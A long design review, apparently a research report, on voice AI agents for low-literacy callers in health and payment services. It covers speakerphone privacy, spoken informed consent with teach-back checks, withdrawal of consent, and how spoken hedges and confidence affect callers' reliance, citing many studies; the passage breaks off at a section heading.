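Handing calls over to a person also takes staff. Kilkari's 2018 figures imply at least 200,000 answered calls a day. If people could ask questions on those calls, and 1% of the calls needed a nurse for ten minutes, there would be at least 2,000 conversations a day, enough to occupy over 40 nurses working eight-hour shifts without a break. The mMitra trial gave live calls to only 35% of women in each group to reflect how few staff were available, and those calls mostly encouraged women to listen.

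*Designing for Amplifying Voices* draws on interviews with 55 garment workers in Bangladesh and proposes live operators at all hours for people who can't use an automated line. That is the right goal, but it needs funding. If no nurse is free, the agent should say so and tell the caller where to go, rather than leave her on hold.

The simpler option is to tell callers to ask someone else. *Another voice in the crowd* explains that most Kilkari messages encourage listeners to contact their local health worker. This tells callers in plain words that the advice is limited, but they have to make the contact themselves. An agent should do more than this when a caller reports heavy bleeding.

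Kilkari's messages come from "Dr Anita", a fictional character. This does fairly little harm when the messages are recorded in advance. Giving the name to an AI agent that composes its own answers would be much worse, because callers could reasonably believe that a doctor had considered their case.

### When other people can hear

In 2020, Alvi, Barooah and colleagues surveyed 627 self-employed women in Gujarat by phone (*Hello, Can You Hear Me?*, 2022). A women's trade union had warned them that many of its members took calls on loudspeaker, often because a husband or in-law wanted to know whom they were talking to, so the interviewers checked for this. In the first round, 65% of the women had the phone on speaker at some point. In Nepal, the figure was 61% for women and 59% for men.

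In Gujarat, women on speakerphone were about 12 percentage points less likely to say they alone decided how to spend their own income. Men in Nepal were 21 points more likely to say so when on speakerphone, but women there showed no similar effect. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether the family had used its savings, hardly changed. People seem to have given the answer their family expected. But speakerphone use wasn't random, and families may be more likely to insist on listening when a woman has less control over money.

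Women in Gujarat who had the same interviewer in the second round were 28 percentage points less likely to use speakerphone, which suggests that trust helped. An agent could keep the same voice and name from call to call, though nobody knows whether that would have the same effect.

Asking "Can anyone hear you?" can cause trouble if someone else hears the question. The interviewers instead said the connection was a bit poor and asked whether the phone was on speaker. A voice agent shouldn't invent a fault, even though the lie is kind when a human tells it. The agent can ask whether the phone is on speaker, or assume that it is. Alvi and colleagues recommend designing every question as if other people will hear both the question and the answer.

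Phone programmes sometimes encourage families to listen together. mMitra messages open with a jingle so that the family will pass the phone to the mother or put the call on speaker. A husband listening in may be helpful when the call gives advice about vaccinations, but his presence may lead a woman to answer falsely when the call asks about contraception.

#### Private questions to a machine

Women may be more willing to answer a machine than a neighbour. Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, compared six ways of asking 315 married women in rural north India ten questions, including some about periods and birth control:

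| How the women answered | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Volunteer read out a paper form | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Voice questions on a web page | 68% |
| Phone agent with a neutral voice | 74% |
| Phone agent with respectful greetings, slower speech and reminders that she could skip or stop | 83% |
| The same, with local dialect and sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

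The subject may explain why this result is the opposite of the one in the large Pakistan study, where human interviewers did better than automated calls. But Maurya did not randomise the women, and only three or four volunteers handled each method, so one awkward volunteer could account for much of a gap between methods.

The fifth row is still encouraging, because reminding women that they could stop did not seem to drive them away. However, the measure is flawed, because a woman who used her right to skip a question lowered the score. And if women reveal more when a machine says "hmm" and "I understand", that is not clearly a success, since they may think they are confiding in a person.

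#### Checking a private fact without announcing it

All this complicates the case for read-backs. If the agent says "You are three months pregnant, is that right?" on loudspeaker, the whole household may hear it. With the phone at her ear, a woman can answer "yes" without revealing much. If she changed an answer because her mother-in-law was listening, a read-back will only confirm the changed answer.

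An agent can match the check to the fact. For the FormBharo form, it might work like this:

| Fact | Risk if others hear it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| District or clinic | Low | Read it back |
| Phone number | Usually low | Offer to use the number she is calling from, or ring the other number |
| Last four digits of national ID | Could help a fraudster | Ask her to key them in twice, and compare |
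| Month of pregnancy | May reveal the pregnancy | Have a health worker check her pregnancy card in person |

These suggestions need testing. Switching from speech to keys confused callers in earlier experiments, and a woman who misremembers her ID will key in the same wrong digits twice. Even being asked the month of pregnancy is revealing, so a woman who wants to keep her pregnancy private needs a way to answer somewhere else. The agent could offer every caller the option to finish the form at the clinic, so that accepting doesn't reveal a caller's reason.

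Calls the agent makes are riskier than calls it receives, because it doesn't know who will pick up. Families share phones, and rural subscribers in India change their SIM cards often. The agent should say that this is an automated call from the health service and ask for the woman it is calling by name, but it shouldn't mention a pregnancy, a clinic visit or an earlier answer until she is on the line. If someone else says she is busy, the agent should ask when to call back and leave no message about her health.

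## Trials of consent without reading

Kilkari enrolled mothers automatically, and FormBharo starts collecting a woman's answers without asking whether she agrees. Medical researchers normally have to ask for consent first, and many work with people who can't read. Some have tested how much those people understood before they agreed.

### What valid consent needs

A person who consents must be capable of deciding, act voluntarily and have enough information in a form they can understand, according to *Understanding the language barriers to translating informed consent documents*, a study of a maternal health trial in Zambia. People must also be able to change their minds. ICH, the international council that sets standards for drug trials, requires researchers to tell participants that they can leave the trial at any time without penalty.

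The main part of ICH's current guideline, E6(R3), took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Researchers must use simple language, answer questions and give people ample time to decide. They can explain a trial by video or obtain consent remotely if that suits the participants.

Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others. A woman may understand exactly what a clinic will do with her health record but agree only because she thinks the nurse will otherwise refuse to see her.

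The Declaration of Helsinki, a code of research ethics that the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964, says that responsibility for protecting participants stays with researchers even after participants consent. A bank or clinic should accept the same principle and not treat a recorded "yes" as an excuse for an unsafe service.

### Witnesses, thumbprints and recordings

If a participant can't read, ICH requires an impartial witness to attend the whole consent discussion, in person or remotely. Someone reads the form aloud and explains it, and the participant agrees aloud and signs if able to. Participants who can't sign often give a thumbprint. The witness then signs to confirm that the explanation was accurate and that the participant seemed to understand it and agreed freely.

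People in the Gambia speak the local languages but rarely write them, so researchers can't just hand out a translated form. *Study protocol for a phase 1/2, single-centre, double-blind, double-dummy, randomized, active-controlled* describes a planned vaccine trial there in which staff agree on a recording in each language and an outsider checks it for accuracy. Local leaders recommend witnesses, who must speak both English and the participant's language. *SUCCEED Africa*, a mental health project in four African countries, plays a recording to participants while a researcher waits to answer questions.

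A voice agent could copy this by playing a fixed, checked recording of the terms and using its language model only to answer questions. If the model rephrased the terms on every call, it might eventually leave out the user's right to refuse.

A witness is harder to reproduce over the phone, and has drawbacks even in person. In *Exploring informed consent in HIV clinical trials*, a Ugandan case study, researchers said that a witness made participants uncomfortable while they gave their thumbprint, and some thought it violated their privacy. The study suggests asking everyone for a thumbprint, so that the request doesn't single out people who can't read. For the same reason, a phone service could offer spoken consent to every caller without asking whether they can read.

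Most people interviewed for *Exploring the consent process among pregnant and breastfeeding women*, about a vaccine trial in Kampala, saw the witness as a legal protection for both sides. One woman disagreed, saying that a witness could later deny what had happened and that banks accept a thumbprint.

The witness may not always be impartial. *Formative research to co-develop a Yoga-based intervention for antenatal depression* (2026) describes a study of pregnant women in rural Maharashtra in which the witness could be a relative or health worker. Either could be someone the woman doesn't want to disappoint.

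The same study recorded spoken consent, which a phone service can do easily. In 2013, India's Supreme Court ordered video recording of consent in all clinical trials. *A Retrospective Study of Ethics Committee Monitoring Checklists* explains that regulators later limited the requirement to vulnerable people in trials of new drugs, and accepted audio alone for patients with HIV or leprosy. A recording can show that the agent left out a fee or talked over a caller, but not whether someone was standing next to the caller telling her what to say.

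### Explaining until the answers are right

Teach-back means asking people to say in their own words what they have been told, and explaining again if they get it wrong. Some studies use a stricter version called teach-to-goal, in which staff repeat the explanation and the questions until every answer is right.

*Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (Sudore and colleagues, 2006) describes a consent process used with 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy. Staff read them a consent form written at a sixth-grade level, then asked seven questions about it. *"Teach-to-Goal" to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar process with 129 older people in jail, using nine questions and a limit of three attempts.

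| Share with every answer right | Sudore and colleagues | Ahalt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After the first attempt | 28% | 46% |
| After the second | 80% | 90% |
| In the end | 98% | 97% |

A single explanation was therefore not enough for most people, even when an experienced person read out a simple form without a time limit. A second explanation helped a lot. In the jail study, four people who had been ready to sign never got everything right, and a service that only asked for a yes would have counted them as informed.

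Neither study had a comparison group that got the explanation without the repeated questions. People may also have learned the expected answers by the second attempt without understanding them any better. A second question should therefore test the same point differently, for example by asking what would happen in a particular situation.

Researchers already use teach-back by phone. *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, the plan for a trial about future medical care, lets staff obtain spoken consent over the phone without a signature and check understanding with four questions. However, participants have a copy of the form, and someone who can't read would need another person to explain it.

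### Video instead of a talk

*A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) reports one of the few randomised trials among people with little schooling. Its 311 participants were adults eligible for a malaria treatment trial, and 77% had no formal education. Half watched a video in their own language, with staff acting out the study and animations showing side effects. The rest had the usual conversation with a field worker.

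Everyone then answered 26 spoken questions. The median score was 64% with the video and 40% with the conversation. In the video group, the median was 68% for men and 67% for women, so the overall 64% looks like a reporting error. With either figure, the video group did much better, but a typical participant in that group still got about a third of the questions wrong. Women scored lower than men after adjustment for other factors.

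The video lasted 19 minutes and the conversation 30 to 35, so the video's better result didn't come from a longer explanation. The question-and-answer sessions after the consent interviews took another 32 minutes on average. A voice agent's 30-second explanation is unlikely to produce similar understanding unless there is far less to explain.

The trial also didn't test the soundtrack without the pictures, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain over the phone. Some participants preferred talking to a person because they could ask questions. A voice agent can take questions too, which gives it an advantage over a recorded video as long as its answers are right.

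Some ideas are hard to explain in any format. In *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population*, an earlier pilot by Afolabi's team, people understood well the risks of the study and that taking part was voluntary, but scored lowest on randomisation. Callers may have similar trouble with abstract terms such as "your data may be shared with third parties", so the agent should name who will get the information.

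#### Why other trials disagree

*Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from adding video to a written consent form. The trial randomised 1,535 people to the form alone or with one of three videos. Among those who consented and took the comprehension test, 87% in the text-only group got at least five of seven questions right, compared with 84–87% in the video groups.

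The most likely explanation is that these participants could already read the form. The trial required them to read English and have a smartphone and an email address. Video can help much more when a person's only alternative is a conversation that varies in quality, so a company shouldn't use a result like this to argue that people who can't read don't need spoken explanations.

Reviews of earlier trials also disagree about whether multimedia helps. Ahalt and colleagues cite two reviews that found good evidence for longer discussions and for testing people and correcting mistakes, but not for multimedia. *Improving patient understanding of intravenous zoledronic acid treatment using an audiovisual resource* (2026) cites a later analysis of 29 randomised trials, in which audiovisual aids improved immediate recall by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate gain, but longer-term results were mixed.

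Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable because researchers write their own questions or use different questionnaires. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, a systematic review, found relatively weak evidence supporting even the most widely used questionnaire.

The number of people who agree is a poor measure of how well they understood, though a company might prefer to count it. *Electronic informed consent*, a review of studies within trials, includes a study in which parents who watched an information video were much less likely to enrol their child (odds ratio 0.25). The video may have put them off for good reasons or bad ones. A company that picks the script with the highest agreement rate could easily end up with the one that explains least.

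### How long people remember

Afolabi and colleagues retested people weekly for four weeks, and the video group scored higher than the conversation group throughout. They projected that the typical person's score would fall below half its starting level after 67 days with the video and 41 days with the conversation, both beyond the end of the study.

People can forget that they gave consent. *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent* followed 240 patients in a Geneva trial, most of them elderly. A month later, 32% of the patients or relatives who had consented didn't know that the patient was taking part. The figure was 31% after written consent from the patient and 36% after oral consent, but only 14 people in the oral group answered.

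These participants were much older than a typical mother on a health line, so the rate may not apply to such mothers. Still, a service that stores records for a year shouldn't assume that callers remember agreeing to the storage. *Understanding and retention of the informed consent process among parents*, a study in rural northern Ghana, treats consent as a continuing conversation that begins with a signature or thumbprint.

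### Why people say yes when they don't mean it

Some people say yes to be polite, to save effort or to obey someone in authority. Survey researchers call the general habit of agreeing acquiescence, and it is one cause of the false yes.

Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, tested how the form of a follow-up question affects people's tendency to agree. People in Chicago answered draft survey questions, and interviewers then asked how they had understood them. After a question about being judged by one's own actions, interviewers asked some people whether they had thought mainly about the judgments of strangers, which the researchers considered an unlikely interpretation. They asked others an open question about who they had pictured doing the judging.

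In the 67 interviews analysed, people agreed fully or partly with 45% of the unlikely interpretations when asked about them directly. People who were asked open-ended questions came up with the same interpretations 23% of the time.

| Share who gave the unlikely interpretation | Asked directly (yes/no) | Asked openly |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 53% | 21% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 31% | 26% |

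If the open answers show what people thought, the yes/no question added 32 percentage points of agreement among people without a degree, but only 5 among graduates. This is a strong reason to be wary of asking "Do you understand?"

However, someone without a bachelor's degree may read well, and nobody in the experiment was consenting to anything. Recognising an interpretation is also easier than recalling it, although Conrad and colleagues think people had too little time to forget. The 53% also can't serve as a false-yes rate for payments, because callers may listen more carefully when their own money is at stake. The experiment mainly shows that the form of the question can matter a great deal, and a question that draws many false yeses may not be worth asking.

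The cause is less certain than the effect. Conrad and colleagues expected Latino participants to agree more often if politeness were the main cause, because earlier research had linked acquiescence to a cultural emphasis on being agreeable. They didn't find this, and Cuban Americans agreed less often than non-Latino white participants. Less educated people may have found the questions harder and said yes to save effort, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

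People may also join or stay in a study out of deference to authority. *Strategies for engaging "hard-to-reach" populations in a panel for digital health research* quotes an expert who said a participant who couldn't understand the consent letter would sign it simply because the expert told him to. In the Gambian focus groups, most people who had only the conversation thought it was morally wrong to leave the study early, while most of those who had watched the video said they could leave at any time. One of the video group had previously assumed that "our doctors will be angry if we leave".

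These are interviews and group discussions, so they don't show how common the problem is. But an agent that calls on behalf of a clinic has some of the clinic's authority, even if its voice is friendly. It should say early that refusing won't affect the patient's care, and the clinic has to make sure this is true.

### Questions that "yes" doesn't answer

An agent can reduce false yeses by asking questions that a polite "yes" doesn't answer. Suppose only clinic staff can see a caller's record:

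| Type of question | Example | What happens if the caller says "yes" to everything |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, true | "Can the nurse see your record?" | She passes without understanding |
| Yes/no, false | "Can your employer see your record?" | She fails, so the agent knows to explain again |
| Choice | "Who can see it: only the clinic, or your employer too?" | The agent knows she hasn't answered |
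| Open | "Who can see your record?" | The agent knows she hasn't answered |

Asking whether a false statement is true catches people who always agree, but it might lead some people to believe that an employer could see the record. A question with two options is easier to answer than an open one, but someone who guesses will be right half the time and has a one in four chance of passing two such questions.

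An open question is the hardest to pass by luck but also the hardest to answer, particularly for someone who is shy or not used to being tested. The agent also has to judge the answer correctly. If the speech recogniser misrecognises the caller's words because of her accent, she could seem confused even though she understood.

Conrad and colleagues' interviewers asked an open question first and read out a list of possible answers only if the person was stuck. A voice agent could sensibly do the same, though no trial described here has compared these types of question for consent by phone.

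### Consent by voice assistant

Most research on consent by voice involves people who use smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa. Outside companies can build apps for Alexa, and many users don't realise that Amazon didn't make them. Amazon's "voice-forward consent" feature lets people approve or refuse an app's request for personal information by speaking, without switching to a phone.

*Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 343 and 594 people. Participants could tell more intrusive spoken requests from less intrusive ones, but they were less likely to accept a spoken request than a written one. The paper attributes this to the mental effort of following a spoken request. A caller who can't read could therefore refuse something useful because the request was too hard to follow.

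Changing how fast the voice said "Accept" and "Decline" also made people more likely to accept, though not in the way predicted. A company could therefore bias the answer without changing the script. Reviewers need to listen to the audio as well as read the text, and the agent should say both options at the same speed and in the same tone.

In *Privacy by Voice*, S.B. Sabir and colleagues (2026) asked users what kind of spoken privacy notice they wanted. After interviewing 21 Alexa users, they designed 20 notices and showed recordings of them to 160 people. Participants generally preferred an interactive spoken notice in Alexa's normal voice, played before the app asked for the information.

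The timing is easy to copy and makes sense for anyone. If the agent explains what it will store only after a woman has described her symptoms, she can no longer choose to withhold them. The choice of voice is less clear, because a familiar voice may be easier to follow but could also make an outside company's request sound as if it came from the clinic.

#### How far this applies to people who can't read

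Both studies are more useful for designing a consent request than for predicting whether low-literacy callers would understand it. Sabir and colleagues measured the preferences of American adults who already used voice assistants. These users probably know that an app can store what they say, but a first-time user may think that nothing is kept after the call ends.

The literate participants could also look up a privacy policy later, which a caller who can't read would struggle to do. Following a spoken request may well take more effort for people with little schooling, since they score lower on some spoken memory tests. It would be reasonable to start with the preferred timing but choose the wording by testing what the intended callers understand.

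### A 30-second request, worked through

Suppose a clinic's phone agent wants to store what a woman tells it about her health. Before asking any health questions, it could say:

> The clinic would like to keep a record of what you tell me about your health today. The nurse will use it when you visit. Only the clinic's nurses and doctors can see it. We will keep it for one year. You can say no, and I will still help you now. If you say yes and later change your mind, you can call this number and say "delete my record".

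The script is 69 words long and takes about 30 seconds to say at 140 words a minute. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite research in which recall was best at around 180 words a minute, but a slower pace seems safer for callers with little schooling. The script covers the purpose, who can see the record, how long the clinic keeps it, and how to refuse or withdraw.

Each sentence has to be true. If the company that runs the agent also keeps the recording, "Only the clinic's nurses and doctors can see it" is false, and the clinic needs to change either the script or the system.

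The agent then says, "I want to check that I explained this well. Who can see your record?" The first sentence shows her that the agent is testing its own explanation, not her intelligence. If someone else might be listening on a shared phone, this question reveals less than one about her symptoms would.

| Caller's response | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| "The nurses and doctors" | Asks whether to save the record |
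| A wrong answer, such as "my employer" | Explains this point again in different words, then asks a new question about it |
| "Yes" | Offers a choice: "Only the clinic, or your employer too?" |
| Silence | Waits, asks whether she wants to hear it again, then offers the same choice |
| "No, don't keep it" | Saves nothing and continues to help |

**After a wrong answer**, the agent should correct the mistake without repeating the whole script. It could say, "Your employer can't see it. Only the people who treat you at the clinic can," and then ask, "If your employer called the clinic, could they hear what is in your record?" If the user is still wrong, the agent doesn't save the record, but it helps with her question and offers to have a health worker explain the record later.

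A surprising answer may still be correct. If a user says "my husband", she may mean that he goes with her to every appointment. The agent should ask what she means before correcting her.

A caller may be silent because of a bad line, a crying baby or a need to think, so FormBharo's three-second wait would be too short. Silence can never count as consent, however many times the agent has asked.

After a refusal, the agent could say, "All right, I won't keep a record. How can I help you today?" This gives a user who pressed the wrong key or misheard a chance to correct the mistake. Asking "Are you sure?" would pressure someone who already finds it hard to say no.

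A caller who correctly says who can see the record may still not want it saved, so the agent has to ask, "Should I save it, or not save it?" If she answers "yes," the agent should ask which she means. Callers may find this fussy, but the worst result is that the record isn't saved, and the caller can still get help.

### When a check becomes an entrance exam

Teach-back lengthens the exchange. If the request in the example takes 30 seconds and the decision 5, the exchange takes 35 seconds without teach-back. Suppose a teach-back question and its answer add 15 seconds, and a second explanation and question add another 25 for callers who need them. If 72% of callers needed the second explanation, as in Sudore and colleagues' study, the exchange would take 68 seconds on average, almost twice as long.

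That is probably too pessimistic for a single question, because the participants had to get all seven right. If mistakes were independent and the questions equally hard, about 83% of people would have got any one question right the first time, and the average time would be about 54 seconds. An extra 20 to 30 seconds seems well worthwhile for a record that lasts a year, but not for each question in a call. For a low-risk choice, such as what time to ring back, a simple question is enough.

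A more serious problem is that researchers often exclude people who can't pass the comprehension test. For example, *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* excludes people after three failed attempts. Exclusion can be justified in research because a study may expose participants to risks without benefiting them. Ahalt and colleagues still worry that excluding people this way could leave those with dementia out of the results, and suggest that a legally appointed representative could consent for them.

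A health service that used the same rule would deny help to the people who most need it. If it allowed only two attempts, it would turn away 10% of callers, assuming they did as well as the people in the jail study. In Sudore and colleagues' study, people with lower literacy and Black participants needed more attempts, so a strict limit would disproportionately exclude groups that already get worse treatment.

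The agent should therefore apply the test only to the thing that needs consent. If a woman doesn't understand how the clinic stores records, it shouldn't store hers, but she can still ask about a fever or the clinic's opening hours. Payments are harder to separate this way, because someone who doesn't understand a loan shouldn't get it from an automated call. The bank should still offer a person who can explain it.

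The service should also count how many callers fail the test, by language, sex and region where the law allows. If one group fails far more often, the script or the recogniser is probably at fault. Dropping the test would make the figures look better without helping callers understand.

### Changing one's mind by voice

A caller who consented by voice should be able to withdraw by voice. None of the trials above tested this, so designers have to rely on the trials' findings about memory and authority.

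The first problem is that people forget. If understanding fades within about two months, a yearly reminder is too late. The agent could say at the start of a later call, "The clinic is keeping the health record you agreed to. Do you want to keep it or delete it?" As with any call about the user's health, it should first check that it is talking to her.

People who remember that they can leave a trial may still feel that leaving would be wrong. ICH allows researchers to ask why someone is leaving and to discuss their concerns, provided the researchers don't interfere with the decision. A company could easily turn that discussion into a sales pitch. A voice agent should therefore act on a request to leave first, and ask for a reason afterwards only if the caller is happy to give one.

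The agent should also recognise requests made in everyday words. A woman who has forgotten the phrase "delete my record" might say "I don't want this any more" or "Take my name out". The agent then needs to find out what she wants to stop, because she may want to end the weekly calls but keep the record for her nurse.

Someone else using a shared phone could withdraw a woman's consent. One solution is to stop collecting and sharing her information as soon as anyone asks, but wait a week before deleting anything so that a health worker can check with her in private. Collection and sharing can easily resume, but a deleted pregnancy history may be gone for good. If she has proved who she is and wants the record deleted immediately, the clinic shouldn't make her wait unless the law requires it to keep the record.

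The agent should tell the user what has happened. If her request to delete a record is still in a queue, the agent can honestly say, "I have asked the clinic to delete your record." It should not say "Your record is gone" until the software confirms the deletion.

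## Studies of spoken uncertainty and AI disclosure

An agent can be unsure whether an action has happened, what the caller said, or what the answer to a question is. For example, it might say "I have asked the clinic to delete your record" when it doesn't yet know whether the record has been deleted. Callers need different words in each case because they have to do different things next.

| What is in doubt | What the agent could say | What the caller does |
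|---|---|---|
| What the caller said | "Did you say fifteen or fifty?" | Chooses or repeats |
| The answer | "I don't know if this medicine is safe in pregnancy. Ask the nurse at your clinic before you take it." | Asks the nurse |
| Whether an action worked | "I asked the bank to send the money to Halima, but it hasn't answered yet. Please don't send it again. I will call you when I know." | Waits |

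Saying only "I'm not sure" is a poor substitute for any of these. A caller who hears it after making a payment may send the money again, and one who hears it after asking about a medicine may think the line is bad and repeat the question.

Sarvam AI's *Government Services Voice Agents*, a guide from an Indian company that makes speech models, gives sensible advice on the first two. The agent should ask callers to repeat what it didn't catch. If it doesn't know an answer, it should say so plainly and send the caller to a helpline. The guide also warns that "visit the portal" means little to someone who has never used a web form, so it suggests also describing the offline route, such as the nearest office and the documents to bring. But its sample instructions, which tell the agent to always mention government portals, don't mention offices, so a developer who copies them could leave out the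 offline route these callers need.

Nearly all the experiments concern the second kind of doubt, and most of the participants were literate people looking at a screen.

### How people react to "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine. Most saw written answers from an AI system that was right half the time. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

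| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but..." on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but..." on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with the unhedged AI. The impersonal hedge had smaller, non-significant effects. The first-person hedge also made people less keen to use the system.

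The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they couldn't help anyone tell which were which. People in the first-person group did about as well on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). The hedges seem to have made them warier of the whole system, which helps when the system is wrong half the time but could easily do harm when it is right 95% of the time.

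Participants could also check answers online, and those in the first-person group reported doing so for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A caller who can't read can't do this, so a hedge may leave them with no answer to rely on. The agent should therefore name someone they can ask.

Later work is mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging reduced people's confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give weak support. A spoken citation such as "The health ministry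 recommends this" may well have that effect, because a caller can't look it up.

#### Small changes in wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
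| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean almost the same thing, yet their figures are 32 points apart. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so some of that gap could be chance. Even so, a team that wants callers to react predictably shouldn't let a language model choose its own hedging phrases.

Translation adds another problem because people respond differently to expressions of confidence and doubt in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw the start of an AI's answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on confident phrases 66% of the time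 in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge is a weak sign of doubt.

Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on confident ones, so an agent that never mentions doubt sounds sure. All the participants had advanced language skills, and the languages did not include Hindi, Swahili or any other language in which voice services reach many people who can't read.

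### Words or numbers

A number such as "70% sure" is more precise than "fairly sure". *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites studies in which numerical confidence improved people's decisions and helped them trust an AI when they should. It also notes that people find such numbers hard to interpret and act on. Words feel more natural, but people disagree widely about what "very confident" means. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis that places 35 phrases on a scale from "impossible" to "definite", but these placements are averages, and an individual caller may understand a phrase differently.

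A common suggestion for people with low numeracy is to express probabilities as natural frequencies, which are counts of people, such as "3 out of 10 women get a headache" instead of "30%". This fits the finding that many low-literate people can handle small numbers. Research on displays also supports it, since pictures showing each case as an icon can help people with low numeracy. But a caller can't see icons, and none of the experiments here tested spoken frequencies with low-literate listeners. It would be sensible to try them with small numbers and the same total throughout, so that the caller never has to compare 3 in 10 with 1 in 25.

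Frequencies are useful for describing risks such as side effects, but less useful for expressing the agent's own doubt. If the agent tells a pregnant woman "I am right about this 7 times out of 10", she still has to work out whether to take the tablet. The agent should turn its confidence into advice she can follow, either by answering her question or by sending her to the nurse.

### What a voice adds

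In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) tested how people use an uncertain forecast when they hear it. They asked 218 Americans to decide whether to salt the roads on each of 12 imaginary nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $3,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least a third. Some participants read the forecast, and others heard the same words from one of six synthetic voices. Both groups also saw a graph without its temperature scale. A third group used a complete graph.

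Listeners made fewer rational decisions than readers did and took more risks. Worryingly, they were also more confident in their decisions (85.5 versus 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100). Memory is one likely reason for these differences, since 69% of listeners typically played the forecast only once and few wrote anything down. Only two of the 218 participants had not finished high school, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be for people with little schooling.

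Speech may also make an answer seem more accurate. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an online experiment with 2,165 Americans, participants rated a system's information as more accurate when it came as both speech and text than as text alone. Stokes and colleagues found no such advantage for speech in trust ratings, although they had in an earlier study.

#### Why fluent speech sounds sure

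According to *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people sound more confident when they speak faster, louder and at a lower pitch, with falling intonation and fewer pauses. The same cues work in synthetic speech. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) reports that synthetic speech sounds more confident without "um" and "uh", and least confident with a filler in the middle of a sentence.

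People usually show some sign that they are guessing. A speech synthesiser reads a guess as smoothly as a fact, unless a developer passes it the language model's confidence and changes the delivery to match. So the agent can sound sure to callers when nothing in the software supports that.

Voice agents should express doubt mainly in words, because added hesitations can also make it harder for callers to tell that they are talking to an AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants classified recorded scam calls as human or AI correctly only 37.5% of the time, and often mistook AI clips with hesitations and breathing sounds for humans. Slowing the voice is safer than adding hesitations. Sarvam AI recommends 85–90% of normal speed for government services, which should help callers follow but could make every answer sound slightly less certain, including the correct ones.

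An agent could also listen for doubt in the caller's voice, since a "yes" after a long pause may be a false yes. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) describes software designed to detect hesitation from timing, pitch and loudness. But Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, found that how certain speakers sounded often differed from how certain they said they were. Hesitation is therefore a good reason for the agent to ask another question, but the agent shouldn't skip a question just because the caller sounds confident.

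### Why a warning on every answer does little

Many chatbots carry a general notice that AI can make mistakes. It is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answer to doubt.

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If it adds a warning to all of them, an answer with a warning is still wrong 10% of the time, so callers who hear the warning every day have good reason to ignore it. If it instead warns on 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, 47% of the 170 answers with a warning are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the rest. Callers who heed these warnings will avoid most mistakes.

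Even a detailed warning may reduce people's stated trust in an AI more than their reliance on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that showed 26 people which claims in an AI's answer had evidence behind them. They trusted the AI less but didn't rely on it significantly less. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect on reliance.

Selective warnings need a good estimate of when the agent is wrong, and asking the language model how confident it is doesn't reliably provide one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites more recent evidence that models' wording still doesn't reliably match their internal confidence.

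A health line can avoid part of this problem with a simple rule outside the model. If nurses have approved an answer to the question, the agent gives it; otherwise, it says that it doesn't know and refers the caller. The rule fails when the software matches a question to the wrong approved answer, but staff can test for that far more easily than they can test how well a model estimates its own uncertainty.

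### Worse answers for less educated users

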